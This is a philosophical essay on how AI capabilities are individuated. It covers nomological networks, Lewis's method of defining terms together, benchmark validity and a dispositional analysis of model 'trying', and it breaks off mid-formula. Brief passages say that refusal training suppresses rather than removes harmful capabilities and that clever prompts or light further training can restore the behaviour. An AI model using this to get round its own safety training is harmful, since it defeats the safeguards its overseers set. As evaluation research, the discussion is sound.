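# Can AI capabilities be identified purely by their relations to other capabilities?

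## What it means to identify a capability

A capability of an AI system is something it can do reliably under suitable conditions once trained, such as adding numbers, translating from German or writing a working program. Developers advertise capabilities and researchers test for them, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of the word. Part of the difficulty is saying what makes arithmetic in a language model the capability it is, and a different one from translation. One proposal is that its relations to the model's other capabilities are enough. Under rival proposals, one must also specify the task the capability is for, or the mechanism inside the system that produces it.

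### Two networks that add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small neural networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, where the count starts again from 0 when it reaches 59. Two of their networks, slightly different in design, learned different methods. Both represent each number as a point on a circle. One network uses the Clock method, which adds the angles of the two points and reads off the result, much as one reads the hand of a clock. The other uses the Pizza method, which takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to.

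The two networks score answers differently. For inputs a and b, each network gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and picks the candidate with the highest. Under the Clock method the logit is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Under the Pizza method this is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero when a and b lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. The intact network compensates by using several circles at once. When Zhong and colleagues cut the Pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

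Now suppose that both networks, left intact, get all 3,481 possible sums right. If capabilities are identified by task, the networks have the same capability, since both add modulo 59. If capabilities are identified by mechanism, the networks would naturally count as having different ones, although this depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, presents the Clock and the Pizza as low-level variants of a single abstract algorithm. The relational proposal is hard to apply here because these networks do nothing except add. It requires a model with many capabilities, where one can ask what addition is connected to.

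Anwar and colleagues classify the options similarly, using addition as their example. On their "domain" conception, a model f has a capability g over a set of inputs A when f and g approximately agree on A. On their "internal computations" conception, a model can add if it contains any circuit that adds, even if that circuit is never active. A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers think causes one behaviour. Their third conception comes from psychological testing and treats capabilities as latent factors, which are unobserved variables posited to explain why scores on several tests rise and fall together. This is the closest of the three to the relational proposal, though a latent factor is still tied to test scores.

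### Capabilities as dispositions

Capabilities fit the category that philosophers call dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as fragility, that we describe by saying what its bearer would do in certain circumstances. *Dispositions* (Mumford 1998) calls the circumstance that triggers a disposition the stimulus, and what then happens the manifestation. For fragility, these might be a blow and a breakage. The manifestation need never occur, and a glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. Likewise, a model that can add still has that capability while it answers a question about Portugal. For addition, the stimulus is a request for a sum, under suitable conditions, and the manifestation is the right answer.

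To individuate a disposition is to determine what makes it that disposition and not another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the standard conception individuates a disposition by its stimulus and manifestation together, while the philosopher Barbara Vetter uses the manifestation alone. Whether a disposition can also be defined by a conditional, such as "if struck, it would break", is a separate dispute. Neither account needs to mention any other disposition, whereas a purely relational view identifies a capability only by its relations to other capabilities.

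Applying either account to a language model takes some care. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, questions like "what month is six months after August?" It answered 82% of them correctly for intervals of up to a year. These questions amount to addition modulo 12, yet the model could not do arithmetic modulo 12 when asked to explicitly. A theorist who identifies capabilities partly by their stimulus can say that these are two capabilities and that Llama has only the first. A theorist who identifies them only by their manifestation has to find the difference there, perhaps in one answer being a month and the other a number.

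### Individuating, detecting, measuring

People easily confuse what a capability is with how to find out whether a model has it. The usual way to find out is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists the capability under evaluation, the task, the test dataset and the metric as separate items. A model can have a capability that a benchmark fails to detect, or score well on the benchmark without having the capability. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, even though it does not break when struck. Similarly, Anwar and colleagues point out that safety training often suppresses a capability without removing it, so a benchmark would wrongly suggest that the model lacks it.

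Conversely, models with equal scores can behave quite differently. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) made 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a version compressed to run on less computing power. In 145 of them, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in half of those 145, one version was right and the other wrong on more than 7% of the questions. In the most extreme case, a noisy one with only 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and exactly as many went from wrong to right. Separately developed models differ more. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of top-tier models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The two perfect adders are the harder case because their answers don't differ at all.

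Some evaluators respond by defining capability more carefully in terms of behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test conditions, so a single failed question is not enough for a diagnosis. This is a sensible working definition, but it leaves the evaluator to decide which conditions belong in one group. Anwar and colleagues note that a model may do well on two seemingly distinct benchmarks by using the same underlying capability, which leads evaluators to count it twice. Evaluators cannot detect this mistake from the two scores alone, because they need some idea of what makes capabilities distinct before they can count them.

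Within one model, one can ask whether addition and month arithmetic are one capability or two, and even whether addition is a single capability. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a formula relating accuracy at addition to the length of the numbers. The formula worked for two models but failed for Google's Gemini Pro, and the paper conjectures that Gemini Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt forced all three models to use a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted all of them, which gives the conjecture some support. If the conjecture is right, anyone who distinguishes capabilities by mechanism must count addition in Gemini Pro as several capabilities.

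Across models, the question is instead whether two models have the same capability. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models add by the Clock method. On a mechanistic view, that would be a reason to say they share a capability. A theory might do well at one level and badly at the other. For example, relations inside Llama might be enough to distinguish its addition from its translation, but not to settle whether another model's addition is the same capability.

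### Relations between capabilities

The debate draws on four relations.

- Scores can correlate across models. If the models that do best at algebra also tend to do best at programming, the two capabilities stand in this relation.
- One capability can be a component of another. Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 on its way to answering that six months after August is February.
- Training on one capability can improve another, as when practice at addition makes multiplication easier to learn. Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that language models have dependencies of this kind, and that training which respects them works better.
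- Two capabilities can share internal machinery. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama that take part in ordinary sums and also in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

The evidence for the component relation in Llama is unusually direct, though it concerns only one model. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the model's internal state that carries the sum in "6+8=" and copied it into an unrelated question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers month questions without interference. They also copied this part of the state from month questions into ordinary sums. Even when Llama had given the wrong month, it then produced the correct sum for that question in 63% of trials. So Llama often gets the month wrong even though it has added correctly.

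Researchers often look for shared machinery using ablation, switching off part of a network to see which behaviours get worse. If switching off the 28 neurons made the model worse at both sums and month questions, that would be further evidence that both depend on those neurons.

These relations differ in how much they can help identify a capability. A correlation of scores holds across a population of models, so it can't be found by studying Llama alone. Correlation and shared machinery are also symmetric, whereas addition is a component of month arithmetic but not the reverse. A one-way relation like this is more useful to a relational theorist because it distinguishes the two capabilities it connects.

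### "Purely" and "intrinsic"

Two views are called "relational", but only the strict one is purely relational. It holds that only a capability's relations to other capabilities make it the capability it is. A complete account of addition would include its relations to everything else the model can do, such as that it is a component of month arithmetic and that practice at it helps with multiplication. It would identify each of those other capabilities in the same way. The account could include that addition shares machinery with another capability, but it could not describe the machinery, explain what it computes, or mention numbers.

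On the anchored relational view, a capability is identified by its place in a network that also contains things other than capabilities, such as inputs, outputs and test scores. Addition might then be whatever leads from "6+8=" to "14" and also contributes to month arithmetic. Such a network is close to what psychologists call a nomological network. The anchored view is much easier to hold than the strict view, but only the strict view implies that relations to other capabilities are enough to identify a capability.

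Here, a characterisation of a capability is intrinsic, as opposed to relational, if it mentions no other capability. Both of the rival proposals are intrinsic in this sense. One cites a task, such as "gives the sum of two numbers modulo 59", and the other cites an internal mechanism, such as "averages two points on a circle and finds the nearest line".

Metaphysicians use "intrinsic" differently. In David Lewis's formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) takes as its starting point, a thing has its intrinsic properties in virtue of how that thing itself is, and any perfect duplicate of it has them too. A mechanism meets this standard because copying the network also copies the mechanism. A task description does not, since it refers to inputs and correct answers, which lie outside the system. This usually makes no practical difference,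 but a model could lose the capability to name the current holder of an office when the office changes hands, without any change inside the model.

However, a description of a power can refer to outside things even when the power does not depend on their existence. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties* gives the example of a key. Its power to open a certain kind of lock seems to involve the locks, yet the key could have that power if it were alone in the world. Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic to their bearers, which is plausible enough for the ability to add, since the right answers never change.

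A property can be both relational and intrinsic, in the metaphysicians' sense of "intrinsic". Having longer legs than arms is a relational property, but it concerns only the person who has it. Similarly, the fact that addition is a component of month arithmetic in Llama concerns only Llama, and an exact copy would share it. So observing that a model's capabilities belong to the model itself is not enough to refute the relational view.

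### Practical consequences

A test may not measure the capability it is named after. For example, researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind, the capability to reason about what other people believe, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the conflicting findings partly to the choice of test questions. Without an account of what the capability is, it is hard to tell whether two studies contradict each other or studied different things. Similarly, anyone who treated the month questions as a test of addition would often blame the wrong capability for Llama's mistakes.

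A second question is whether developers can test for a capability, or remove it, on its own. They may want to take a dangerous capability out of a model and keep the rest. This is difficult in practice because capabilities share machinery, so disabling the neurons that serve one may damage others. The strict relational view would make it difficult in principle too. If a capability's relations make it what it is, a test confined to that capability could never establish which capability it was, and removing it would change the identity of every capability related to it.

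## The view that a capability is its place in a network

Psychologists faced a similar problem. Nobody can compare a test of anxiety with anxiety itself, and no single behaviour serves as the standard for it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that anxiety's connections to other things could take the place of a direct definition. The relational view of AI capabilities borrows heavily from their proposal.

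### Attributes and their laws

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "construct" for an attribute that psychologists postulate and assume is reflected in people's test performance. They held that we make clear what a construct is by setting out the laws in which it occurs, which together form a nomological network. These laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with other constructs. They can be statistical, so a reliable correlation counts as a law.

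Their example is an imaginary test, X. Students' scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X could therefore measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition. X also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does, although no single correlation would establish much.

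One advantage of this view is that it allows very different procedures to measure the same thing. Physicists cannot measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room in the same way, but their theory connects both procedures to one quantity. Similarly, a theory of how capabilities are related could justify saying that a small model and a large one are both capable of arithmetic, even when the tests suited to them have no questions in common.

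The account can also accommodate attributes that have no simple description in terms of behaviour. Psychologists built one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, from the answers of patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone later scored high on the scale, and so did professional actors. Cronbach and Meehl challenged the reader to write a brief description of behaviour that covers both groups. Reasoning may be similarly hard to describe as a single task, since the description has to cover legal arguments as well as number puzzles.

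Cronbach and Meehl, however, accepted a construct as scientific only if some of the laws in its network involve observable quantities. Connections between constructs were not enough for them, which makes theirs an anchored view. They also admitted that a sparse network leaves the meaning of its constructs vague. They wrote that psychologists will be able to say what anxiety is only when they know every law about it.

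Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025) observe in *ALIGNS* that these laws are still missing seventy years later. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers even follow the advice to use nomological networks when they validate a measure. So psychology offers a theory of how a network could define an attribute, but few finished examples.

### Defining several terms at once

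If working memory helps to define reasoning, and reasoning helps to define working memory, the definitions seem circular. The philosopher David Lewis showed how to avoid this by defining all the terms of a theory together. He gave the full logical treatment in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and an easier version in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

In the easier version, a detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. He tells a long story about them, in which X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda and Y set a time bomb in the attic. Nobody in the room has heard these names before. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, the listeners can conclude without any further assumption that X is Plum.

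Applied to a scientific theory, the method goes as follows.

1. Join all the claims of the theory into one long sentence.
2. Sort its vocabulary. Lewis calls the words that the theory introduces T-terms, and all the words that people already understood O-terms. An O-term need not describe anything observable. It may be mathematical, or a word like "because".
3. Replace each T-term with a variable. Any set of things that makes the resulting formula true is a realisation of the theory.
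4. Define each T-term as the matching member of the theory's only realisation.

Lewis later treated everyday psychology as a theory of this sort. He proposed collecting the platitudes about how stimuli, responses and mental states cause one another. Pain is then whatever state occupies pain's place in the causal network these platitudes describe. A relational theorist can define capabilities in the same way.

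### Three capabilities and two test scores

Take a small theory about one language model. Its T-terms are "reasoning", "arithmetic" and "working memory", which is the capability to hold information ready while using it. The theory makes four claims:

- Working memory is a component of reasoning.
- Working memory is a component of arithmetic.
- Reasoning contributes directly to the model's score on a test of syllogisms, which are short arguments such as "all cats are mammals, Tom is a cat, so Tom is a mammal".
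- Arithmetic contributes directly to the model's score on a test of sums.

Write C(p, q) for "p is a component of q" and D(p, s) for "p contributes directly to score s". Let S be the syllogism score and A the sums score. Putting x for reasoning, y for working memory and z for arithmetic turns the theory into this formula:

C(y, x) and C(y, z) and D(x, S) and D(z, A)

Reasoning is the x in the only triple of capabilities (x, y, z) that satisfies the formula. Working memory is the y, and arithmetic is the z.

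On this definition, reasoning is the capability that contributes directly to the syllogism score and shares a component with the capability that contributes directly to the sums score. The definition is no longer circular, because a reader can understand it without knowing what working memory or arithmetic is. It is still relational, because nothing can satisfy it unless the model has other capabilities that stand in the right relations.

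The method leaves the O-terms undefined, so anyone who uses the definitions must already understand them. Here the O-terms are the names of the two scores, "is a component of", "contributes directly to", and the word "capability" itself, which limits what the variables can stand for. Lewis likewise takes for granted a vocabulary for stimuli, responses and causes in his treatment of the mind. His method therefore supports the anchored view. Without the two scores, the theory would contain only the claim that reasoning and arithmetic share a component, which would remain true if reasoning and arithmetic were swapped.

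Lewis allowed that a circle of definitions might be correct. "Red" might be defined through the sensation of red, and the sensation through the colour. But he granted that nobody could learn what both terms mean from the circle alone. A defender of the strict view might say the same about capabilities, and add that people need tests only to find out which capability is which. That defence works only if exactly one assignment of capabilities to places in the network fits the relations.

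Even with the scores included, the small theory's formula may fit two triples. Understanding the instructions is plausibly a component of both reasoning and arithmetic, so it could take the middle place instead of working memory. Lewis's rule is that when a theory has several realisations, its new terms name nothing. He applied the rule even to a case where Peacock plays the part of Y in both of two rival triples. By the same rule, "reasoning" and "arithmetic" would name nothing, although only the middle place differs between the two triples. One could relax the rule and let a term refer whenever it picks out the same thing in every realisation, but this is not Lewis's proposal.

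The natural remedy is to add a claim that distinguishes the two capabilities. For example, one might give the model lists of digits to repeat, and add that working memory, but not understanding instructions, explains why it makes more mistakes on long lists than on short ones. This rules out understanding instructions, but it requires another test.

Lewis thought it was enough for exactly one set of things to actually fit the theory, even if other sets could have fitted it. He also allowed for mistakes. If the detective gets one time wrong, nobody fits his story exactly, but X can still name Plum if Plum, Peacock and Mustard come closest to fitting it, and close enough. For mental states, Lewis required only that most of the platitudes hold.

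The occupant of a place can also differ between systems. Lewis accepted that different neural states might play the role of pain in different species. Likewise, one large model could add by the Clock method and another by the Pizza method, and each method could occupy addition's place in the network. A relational theorist who identifies addition with that place will say that the models share a capability despite their different mechanisms.

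### Freiesleben's network for language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben applies Cronbach and Meehl's account to large language models (LLMs). He starts from the worry that people who read that a model can reason will assume it also has other traits they would expect in a person who reasons well, such as a good memory and broad knowledge. He asks what would justify calling a benchmark a test of reasoning, and compares three accounts of what makes a test valid.

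Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben considers this causal account too demanding for language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning.

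Freiesleben considers three replies from defenders of the causal account. They could point to research that traces behaviour to internal mechanisms, but he answers that it has succeeded mainly with narrow matters, such as addition or facts about Paris. They could insist that without a causal attribute, nobody is measuring a capability. He thinks this is too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. Finally, they could equate a capability with the corresponding behaviour. But a model's behaviour on theory-of-mind questions does not cause its behaviour on reasoning questions, so this version would leave only a network of statistical relations, much like the one he favours. His case against the causal account rests partly on the current state of research, so better evidence about mechanisms would weaken it.

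The inferential account comes from the psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. They ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. This avoids any commitment to hidden attributes. Freiesleben objects that the account makes validity depend on so much, including the ethical consequences of using a test, that it is hard to say where validity is established. The account also leaves open what the test measures. Kane holds that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network behind them, so the inferential and network accounts can be combined. Freiesleben notes that in 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues built such networks into an inferential framework for evaluating AI.

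Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because it gives "reasoning" a definite meaning without assuming an inner attribute. For the network itself he turns to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which many psychologists regard as the best supported theory of its kind. It arranges abilities on three levels:

| Level | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A general factor, g | Often interpreted as general intelligence |
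| Middle | Broad capabilities | Reasoning, working memory capacity, processing speed, visual processing, long-term retrieval |
| Bottom | Narrow tasks | Continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13; judging a syllogism; planning a search in several steps |

Reasoning is linked downwards to the tasks that make it up and sideways to the other broad capabilities. The general factor, g, explains why people who do well at one broad capability tend to do well at the others. Freiesleben treats g as optional and does not claim that it is a real thing in the head.

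He knows this is a theory about people, but he begins with it because it is mature and keeps the technical use of "reasoning" close to what people ordinarily mean. He expects that reasoning may occupy a different place in language models. His procedure for designing a benchmark has four steps.

1. Draw up the network before writing any test. The researcher lists the tasks that make up the capability, gives each a weight, and states how the capability should relate to others. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and should be independent of emotional intelligence.
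2. Build a benchmark for each task. Its questions should represent the task fairly and should not have appeared in the models' training data. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should agree. If someone wants to use the scores to choose a model for a job, such as filling in tax forms, the scores should predict success at that job.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for each capability, do this for all the models on a leaderboard, and check whether the capabilities correlate as the network predicts.
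4. Where they do not, revise the benchmarks or the network. The data alone cannot settle which is at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark designers are only beginning to validate their tests rigorously.

Freiesleben holds the anchored view. His statement that constructs "derive their identity from their functional role within the system" could be read as the strict view, but in the same sentence he describes the network as anchored in observable data. He later writes that relations to other capabilities determine only part of the meaning of reasoning; the tasks determine the rest.

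His procedure identifies a capability mostly by the tasks used to measure it. A researcher chooses the tasks that make up the reasoning score before calculating any correlation with working memory, so the relations among capabilities serve mainly as a check. Without the sequence puzzles and syllogisms in his example, reasoning would be whatever correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence, and arithmetic might fit that description just as well.

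He is also writing about what capability words mean, which is not quite the same as what makes a capability in a model the one it is. He says that researchers with different networks have different conceptions of reasoning. This leaves open whether anything in the model fits either conception.

### Whether more tasks would secure a unique fit

Borsboom and colleagues want a test to refer to a real attribute, and they doubt that a network can identify one. In a passage that Freiesleben quotes, they write, "Few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology can be unambiguously identified in this way."

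This objection matters for Lewis's method because a network's terms refer to nothing if several sets of attributes fit it. If exactly one set fits, the network that gives the terms their meaning also fixes what they refer to. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis saw no good reason for scientists not to hope for a unique fit. But in his own examples, people confirm the fit by looking inside the system. For instance, biologists might posit a hormone through its effects on the body, and biochemists might later find that the gland responsible secretes only one substance. Listing more effects would not give them the same assurance.

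In reply, Freiesleben blames the thin networks that psychologists have had to use. He is right that testing the same people on many constructs is hard, while running the same language model on additional tasks is easy. Larsen and colleagues report that studies of human questionnaires can usually validate only 7 to 30 items at a time, because people answer less reliably when surveys get longer. Freiesleben also cites research that characterises words by their relations to other words in large collections of text. This research is weaker support because it concerns the meanings of words, not the capabilities of models.

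More tasks would often help. For example, the digit lists in the small theory separate working memory from understanding instructions. But a new task rules out candidates only if the rival candidates would affect performance on it differently. If a model always used two capabilities together and to the same extent, no number of task scores would separate them. A new task may also require a new capability to explain it, which adds another unknown to the theory along with another claim. The researcher also has to estimate the correlations from the models on the leaderboard, and extra tasks don't increase the number of models.

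Larsen and colleagues provide a useful case, although it concerns questionnaires for people and not tests of AI systems. They trained a language model to judge which questionnaire items measure the same thing, and used it to build networks with more than 550,000 items in total. They then took 31 items from a widely used anxiety questionnaire and 35 from its depression counterpart. When they analysed the 66 items alone, most separated into an anxiety group and a depression group, but most attached to one broad dimension of emotional distress when they placed the same items in a network of 17,180.

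So a much larger network made the distinction less sharp. Anxiety and depression may overlap this much, and if so, the larger network is more accurate. But the similarities come from a language model's representations of the items' wording, and people's answers might separate the two conditions more clearly. Still, the case gives no reason to expect that adding indicators will match each familiar word to a single, distinct attribute.

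Freiesleben's reply therefore shows that a unique fit is more likely for language models than for people, but not that researchers will get one. To the extent that the reply succeeds, it does so by adding tasks, which the strict view has to leave out.

### When the expected relations fail

A larger network also contains more claims that could be false. Lewis pointed out that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing. If the human network is badly wrong about language models, then "reasoning", as that network defines it, refers to nothing in them.

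Freiesleben mentions studies that suggest such a mismatch, with very high scores on reasoning and very low scores on working memory. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the network predicts a correlation across models. Even if every model had strong reasoning and weak working memory by human standards, the models with the best working memory could still be the best reasoners. To show that the relation fails or reverses, researchers would have to compare many models on both capabilities.

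Lin (2027) describes a more serious problem in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. People who agree that they are extroverts should deny that they are introverts, but models sometimes agree with both statements. Lin warns that models' answers to personality questionnaires may not fall into the five groups found in people's answers, and that high scores for conscientiousness may not predict conscientious behaviour. Correlations between measures can also shift with the model, the wording of the prompt, or the setting that controls how random the answers are, and a network whose relations change in this way cannot give its terms a stable meaning.

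Most of these examples concern personality and values, and a model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do. A model that agrees with contradictory statements may simply tend to agree. But Lin also cites evidence about capability tests, where trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces, different punctuation or reordered examples, have changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A missing correlation might therefore result from the test's format rather than the relation between the capabilities. This supports Freiesleben's advice to suspect the benchmarks first, but it is also a reason for some suspicion of the correlations that do appear.

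A relational theorist can tolerate some failures, because Lewis allows for theories that are only nearly true. But it is unclear how many failures are too many, and Lewis himself called the idea of a near fit hard to analyse. The alternative is to give language models a network of their own. Lin recommends something close to this, "computational analogs" of human constructs, which keep the construct's role in theory but allow for a different mechanism. This is in the spirit of the relational view, but it requires enough of the role to carry over from people to models. A network fitted entirely to the models' own scores would avoid the mismatch with human psychology, but "reasoning" in that network might differ from what people mean by the word. Freiesleben started with a human theory partly to keep that meaning.

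## Capabilities defined by the task they are for

For those who identify capabilities by task, addition is the capability to give the sum of two numbers on request, whatever else the model can do. This definition requires only agreement about what the task is. People agree about what it is to add two numbers, though they may disagree about what "reasoning" means in a language model.

Defining a capability by its task applies the standard view of dispositions, which identifies each one by its stimulus and manifestation. People can tell fragility from solubility without knowing how the two are related, and they should be able to tell addition from translation in the same way.

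One argument for identifying capabilities by task is that it works even for the two small networks that only add. It also allows very different systems to share a capability. A pocket calculator and a language model can both multiply, although the calculator has hardly any of the language model's related capabilities.

The task also determines what counts as a mistake. If a model answers "58" to "What is 23 + 34?", it is wrong because the sum is 57. Its other capabilities might explain why it gave that answer, but they don't make the answer wrong.

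Claims about how capabilities are related also seem to presuppose tasks. Researchers who report that practice at addition helps with multiplication must already distinguish the two by the questions they ask. A relational theorist can reply that what researchers learn first need not be what makes a capability the one it is. That is fair, but even Lewis's method needed test scores to tell reasoning from arithmetic.

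### Trying and succeeding

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin take the task as given and ask what it takes for a model to be able to do it. On the simplest account, a model can add if it would give the right answer whenever someone asked for a sum. Harding and Sharadin explain why this is too simple and offer a replacement.

To test a capability, an evaluator needs a set of queries and a rule for what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs 57. The evaluator also needs a prompting strategy to turn each pair into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?" Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and parameters, so the prompting strategy and the method for choosing output words are background conditions, like the lighting during an eye test, rather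 than parts of the model.

A program that picks every word at random will occasionally output the right answer, so a capability should require reliable success. Even reliable success can be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries by picking out the vases in the best condition. This works as long as the forgeries happen to be in worse condition, but Kevin can't detect forgeries.

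BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote questions on which these shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin's solution adapts an old analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do something provided they would do it if they tried. On their version, a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across the queries for X, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X. They call being directed at X in this sense "trying", but they don't assume that the model has intentions or a will.

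They propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. If a model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but rewording "What is 23 + 34?" as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not.

A model can try to add and fail, so the test for whether it is trying to add must not require correct answers, but this makes the test easy to pass. Suppose a model answers "782" to "What is 23 + 34?" because it multiplies. Its output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when the question is reworded, so by these two criteria it is trying to add. Harding and Sharadin's broader requirement is that adding must be the best explanation of the output. The model doesn't meet it, because multiplying explains "782" better.

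The evaluator therefore has to compare addition with other tasks. This comparison doesn't involve the model's other capabilities, so it isn't the concession that a relational theorist might take it to be. Adding can explain a network's answers better than multiplying does even if the network has never been able to multiply.

On this account, reliability means succeeding across many queries. Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold, and they note that even one success may be a concern for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech. They require only one set of background conditions in which the model tries and reliably succeeds, not success across many prompting strategies.

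In practice, the evaluator chooses several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts, and calculates the success rate for the rest. If the evaluator discards nearly all the outputs, the remaining evidence is weak.

### When one prompt fails and another succeeds

Suppose a model answers "58" when asked "What is 24 + 34?" An evaluator then puts the instruction "Whatever I ask, output 57" in front of the same question, and the model answers "57". It has given the wrong sum, but nobody would conclude that it can't add.

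Harding and Sharadin consider this instruction placed before a different question, "What is 23 + 34?", whose answer is 57. They argue that the model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add, since it is only repeating a number. By the same reasoning, its failure on 24 + 34 is no evidence that it can't add. The evaluator can check this explanation by changing the number in the instruction to 61. If the model then answers "61", it was following the instruction in both cases, and the evaluator should discard both answers and rely on its answer to the question without the instruction.

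Philosophers call a disposition masked when something prevents it from manifesting without removing it. Packing material, for example, masks the fragility of a glass. In the addition example, the instruction masks the model's ability to add. The model can still add when it receives the question, but it doesn't output the sum.

Harding and Sharadin use the term for content filters, external programs that block harmful outputs before users see them. If a filter worked perfectly, the model and filter together would lack the harmful capability, but the model alone would still have it. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which we can't break while it is wrapped but are still generally able to break.

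Elicitation, which means finding a prompt that reveals a capability, often seems to remove an obstacle to using a capability the model already has. According to Harding and Sharadin, putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps partly by getting the model to try the right task. They think chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps, instead makes it more likely to succeed at what it is already trying to do.

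Letting a model write out its steps gives it an aid, like giving a person pencil and paper, rather than removing an obstacle. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model that can add only with written steps can still add, because it succeeds under some conditions. An evaluator who wants to know whether it can add without them has to treat that as a different task.

The analysis also gives a plausible account of safety training. Harding and Sharadin argue that when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, it usually tries less often but would succeed as often as before if it did try. This explains why a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

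But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. It would seem natural to say the capability was gone, even if the model would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have long raised the same problem about people who would succeed at something if they tried but cannot try. Harding and Sharadin say they could amend the analysis to require that some suitable action is available to the model, where an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it.

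They also recommend reporting how often a model attempts a task as well as whether it can succeed. An August 2026 article in *Science*, led by José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, gives some support for keeping the two apart. According to Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA*, it proposes evaluating AI systems by profiles of both capabilities and propensities.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

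Most questions given to a language model require more than one capability. A physics problem may require factual knowledge, calculation and careful reading. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate each question on how much it demands of each of several capabilities.

Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales. Eleven cover broad cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it, which make a question harder without demanding more of those capabilities or more knowledge. They also record how hard it is to guess the answer.

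Each scale has a written guide that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) could answer a question at level l, or about one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be at level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

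Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions. Three of them rated each question, and they discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. This is encouraging, but the check would have been more independent if the raters had not helped to develop the scales.

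A model's ability on a scale comes from its success rate at each level of demand. The procedure fits an S-shaped curve to these rates, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

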